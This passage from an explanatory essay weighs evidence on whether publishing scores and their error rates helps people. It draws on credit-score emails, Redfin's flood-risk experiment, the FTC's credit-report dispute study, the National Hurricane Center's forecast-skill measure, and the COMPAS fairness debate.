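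The emails made borrowers about 4% less likely to fall at least 30 days behind on a debt, or roughly 7 fewer people per 1,000. Average FICO scores rose by less than one point. These averages include everyone who ignored the emails, so the effect on people who looked at their score was probably larger. In a survey, borrowers who had received the emails were also less likely to overestimate their scores, which suggests that some had lowered estimates that were too high.

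The effect is small, but the sample was large enough to detect it, and an email costs almost nothing to send. The borrowers also had a clear next step, because paying on time can improve a credit score. A homeowner who sees a low Zestimate or a high flood score has fewer options. Borrowers weren't told how accurate the score was, so the experiment can't show whether people would trust an inaccurate number less if they knew its error.

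### Showing house hunters the flood risk

Redfin ran a much larger experiment with First Street's flood scores, which come mainly from a physical simulation. From September 2020 to January 2021, the website randomly assigned 17.5 million users to see or not see the scores of the homes they looked at (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024, *Expecting Climate Change*).

Pro Builder's *Does Access to Flood-Risk Data Impact Homebuyer Decisions?* compares users who had been looking at homes with an average flood-risk score of 8.5 out of 10. Those who could see the scores bid on homes averaging 3.9, while those who could not see them bid on homes that still averaged 8.5. Buyers gave up some other features they wanted for a safer home, and the effect did not differ significantly between Republican and Democratic counties.

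That is a very large effect, but it applies to one group. Redfin says bids changed only among users who had been viewing homes with severe or extreme risk, with no statistically significant change among people viewing safer homes. Most people who browse listings never bid, so the result also depends on far fewer than 17.5 million people. *Expecting Climate Change* (Metcalfe, 2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, dates from October 2024, more than three years after the experiment ended. Registering a trial beforehand commits researchers to particular comparisons, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking group afterward. The random assignment is still strong evidence that the scores changed behavior, but the size of the effect is less certain.

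A newer study shows that sellers lose money because of flood risk labels. First Street calls a score of 7 or 8 "severe" and a 9 or 10 "extreme". *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure* compares homes just on either side of that line, before and after property websites began to show the labels. Homes labeled "extreme" sold for 3.3% less, or $13,200 on a $400,000 home, and took a week longer to sell.

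Homes just above and just below the line have almost the same estimated risk, which suggests that much of the discount is a reaction to the label rather than the danger. Buyers may have noticed the label without understanding how small the difference in risk was. An error that moves a home over the line could therefore cost its owner thousands of dollars.

These experiments show that people respond to a number, which is a reason to make it accurate before publishing it. Neither tested the effect of a website showing the error as well. An inexpensive experiment could test this by adding "our models often disagree about this house" to half of the listings, but nobody appears to have run one.

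### Whether people get mistakes corrected

Disclosure can also help people find errors and have them fixed. The best evidence is on credit reports. When someone disputes an entry, the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested how well disclosure works in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people read their reports from the three large credit bureaus and dispute any errors that could affect their scores.

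| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,001 | 100% |
| Found an error that could matter | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

People in a better risk category can usually borrow more cheaply. About 200 million Americans had credit files at the time, so 5% would be about 10 million people. A change after a dispute doesn't always mean the original record was wrong, because bureaus must also delete information they can't verify. But the study counted only errors that people noticed.

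A more favorable study, published a year before the FTC's, was paid for by the credit bureaus' trade association. In it, the Policy and Economic Research Council found that disputes raised the score by 25 points or more for fewer than 1% of the reports it examined. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the industry's study counted reports while the FTC counted people, who usually have three reports each, and because a borrower near the edge of a risk category can move up with a gain of much less than 25 points.

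The FTC's participants also had an expert's help, and many people would not have understood the reports alone. Even so, some participants did not persist. The FTC later contacted 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favor. Of these, 84 still believed that some of the information was wrong, but half of those 84 planned to give up their disputes.

Later figures suggest that pressure from a regulator matters. The CFPB reported in January 2022 that the three bureaus provided some form of relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it tracked in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus say that many complaints come from companies that charge people to "repair" their credit. That may explain part of the fall, but people's credit records are very unlikely to have changed that much in two years. Nobody publishes comparable figures for appeals of wildfire scores, so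 outsiders can't tell whether homeowners do any better.

### Whether publishing errors improves the number

The US National Hurricane Center is the strongest example of a publisher that tests its own numbers in public. After each season, its specialists use all the available data to reconstruct each storm's path and strength, then publish the errors in the center's official forecasts and in the models behind them. Most of those models are physical simulations or older statistical formulas, and newer ones use machine learning.

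The center doesn't judge itself by the average error alone, because some seasons have storms that are harder to predict. It compares each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only a storm's recent movement and the behavior of past storms:

Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

Suppose the baseline misses by 200 miles on average in one season and the official forecast misses by 70. The skill is 65%. If the next season's storms are more erratic, the baseline might miss by 300 miles and the official forecast by 90. The forecast error has grown, but the skill has risen to 70%, so the forecasters did better relative to the baseline even though the storms were harder to predict.

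Home-value websites could also report skill, the percentage by which a model's error is lower than a simple baseline's. If copying the asking price gave a median error of 2%, Zillow's 1.78% on listed homes would be a skill of only 11%. Readers would learn far more about the model from that figure than from the 1.78%.

The center also tests calibration. When it gives patches of bad weather a 30% chance of becoming a tropical storm or hurricane, it later checks how many did. It uses past errors to draw the cone on its maps. The cone is wide enough at each point to have contained two thirds of the official forecasts' errors over the previous five years, whereas Zillow gives no such probability for its range.

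The center's forecasts of a storm's position one to three days ahead now have errors about a quarter as large as in 1990. Some of that improvement came from better satellites, computers and models rather than from publication. But the published record also showed that forecasts of storms' strength barely improved through the 1990s and 2000s. In 2009 the government started a program to cut errors in both position and strength by 20% within five years and 50% within ten. Setting such a target requires an agreed measure of error. Strength forecasts have improved since then.

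Hurricane forecasting has three advantages that most reference numbers lack. The National Hurricane Center makes hundreds of forecasts a season and knows the outcome within days. Its forecasts don't change where a storm goes, whereas a Zestimate can influence the sale price it is later tested against. And the center doesn't sell its forecasts, so a bad year may embarrass it but won't lose it customers, while a private company has a reason to choose the accuracy measure that makes it look best. Among reference numbers, odds for major sports come closest to having such quick and frequent results.

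There seems to be no study of whether companies that publish the errors in their home values, property risk scores or credit scores make those numbers more accurate faster than companies that don't. The hurricane forecasting record makes it plausible that they do, but does not prove it.

### Who has to use the information

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure moves the work from the company to the reader. They say that lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people, but that most people don't read what companies tell them, don't understand what they read, or can't do much about it.

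Much of the evidence supports critics of disclosure. A New Yorker applying for 50 jobs would have to search 50 websites for audits and, at the rate the students found them, would turn up about two or three. Someone who then decides not to apply loses a chance of a job, while the employer loses one applicant out of hundreds. Wisconsin's cautions leave a judge to work out how reliable an untested score is, which the company or the state could have done once for everyone.

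The best reply is that a disclosure can work even if only a few skilled readers use it. Journalists can publish what they find, rivals can advertise that they are more accurate, and regulators can investigate. Wisconsin's warning about minority defendants came partly from this kind of work. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the court cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Its reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who faced no new charges, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants.

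The company replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk reoffend.

| | People rated high-risk | People who don't reoffend | Of those, rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 600 | 560 | 240 (43%) |
| Second group | 200 | 720 | 80 (11%) |

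The score is equally well calibrated for both groups, but people in the first group who never reoffend are about four times as likely to get a high rating as their counterparts in the second. A judge who saw one score at a time could not have noticed this. The reporters needed only a large set of scores and the later outcomes, not the secret formula.

New York's law also offers some support for the reply. Researchers and a civil liberties group collected the published audits, the city reviewed the companies on their lists, and state auditors then showed how weak that review had been. No job seeker could have done this alone. But this scrutiny reached only the employers that had published something, and the other 373 in the students' sample remained as hard to judge as before.

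The critics are therefore mostly right about notices given to one person at the moment of a decision, unless that person has an obvious next step, as the borrowers did. Disclosure to skilled outsiders works better, but only if they can obtain past predictions and outcomes in bulk and can tell which companies have failed to publish. New York could fix much of its problem by keeping all the audits in one public register and requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short statement there, even if the employer believes the law doesn't apply. A missing statement would then be evidence that the employer had broken the rule.
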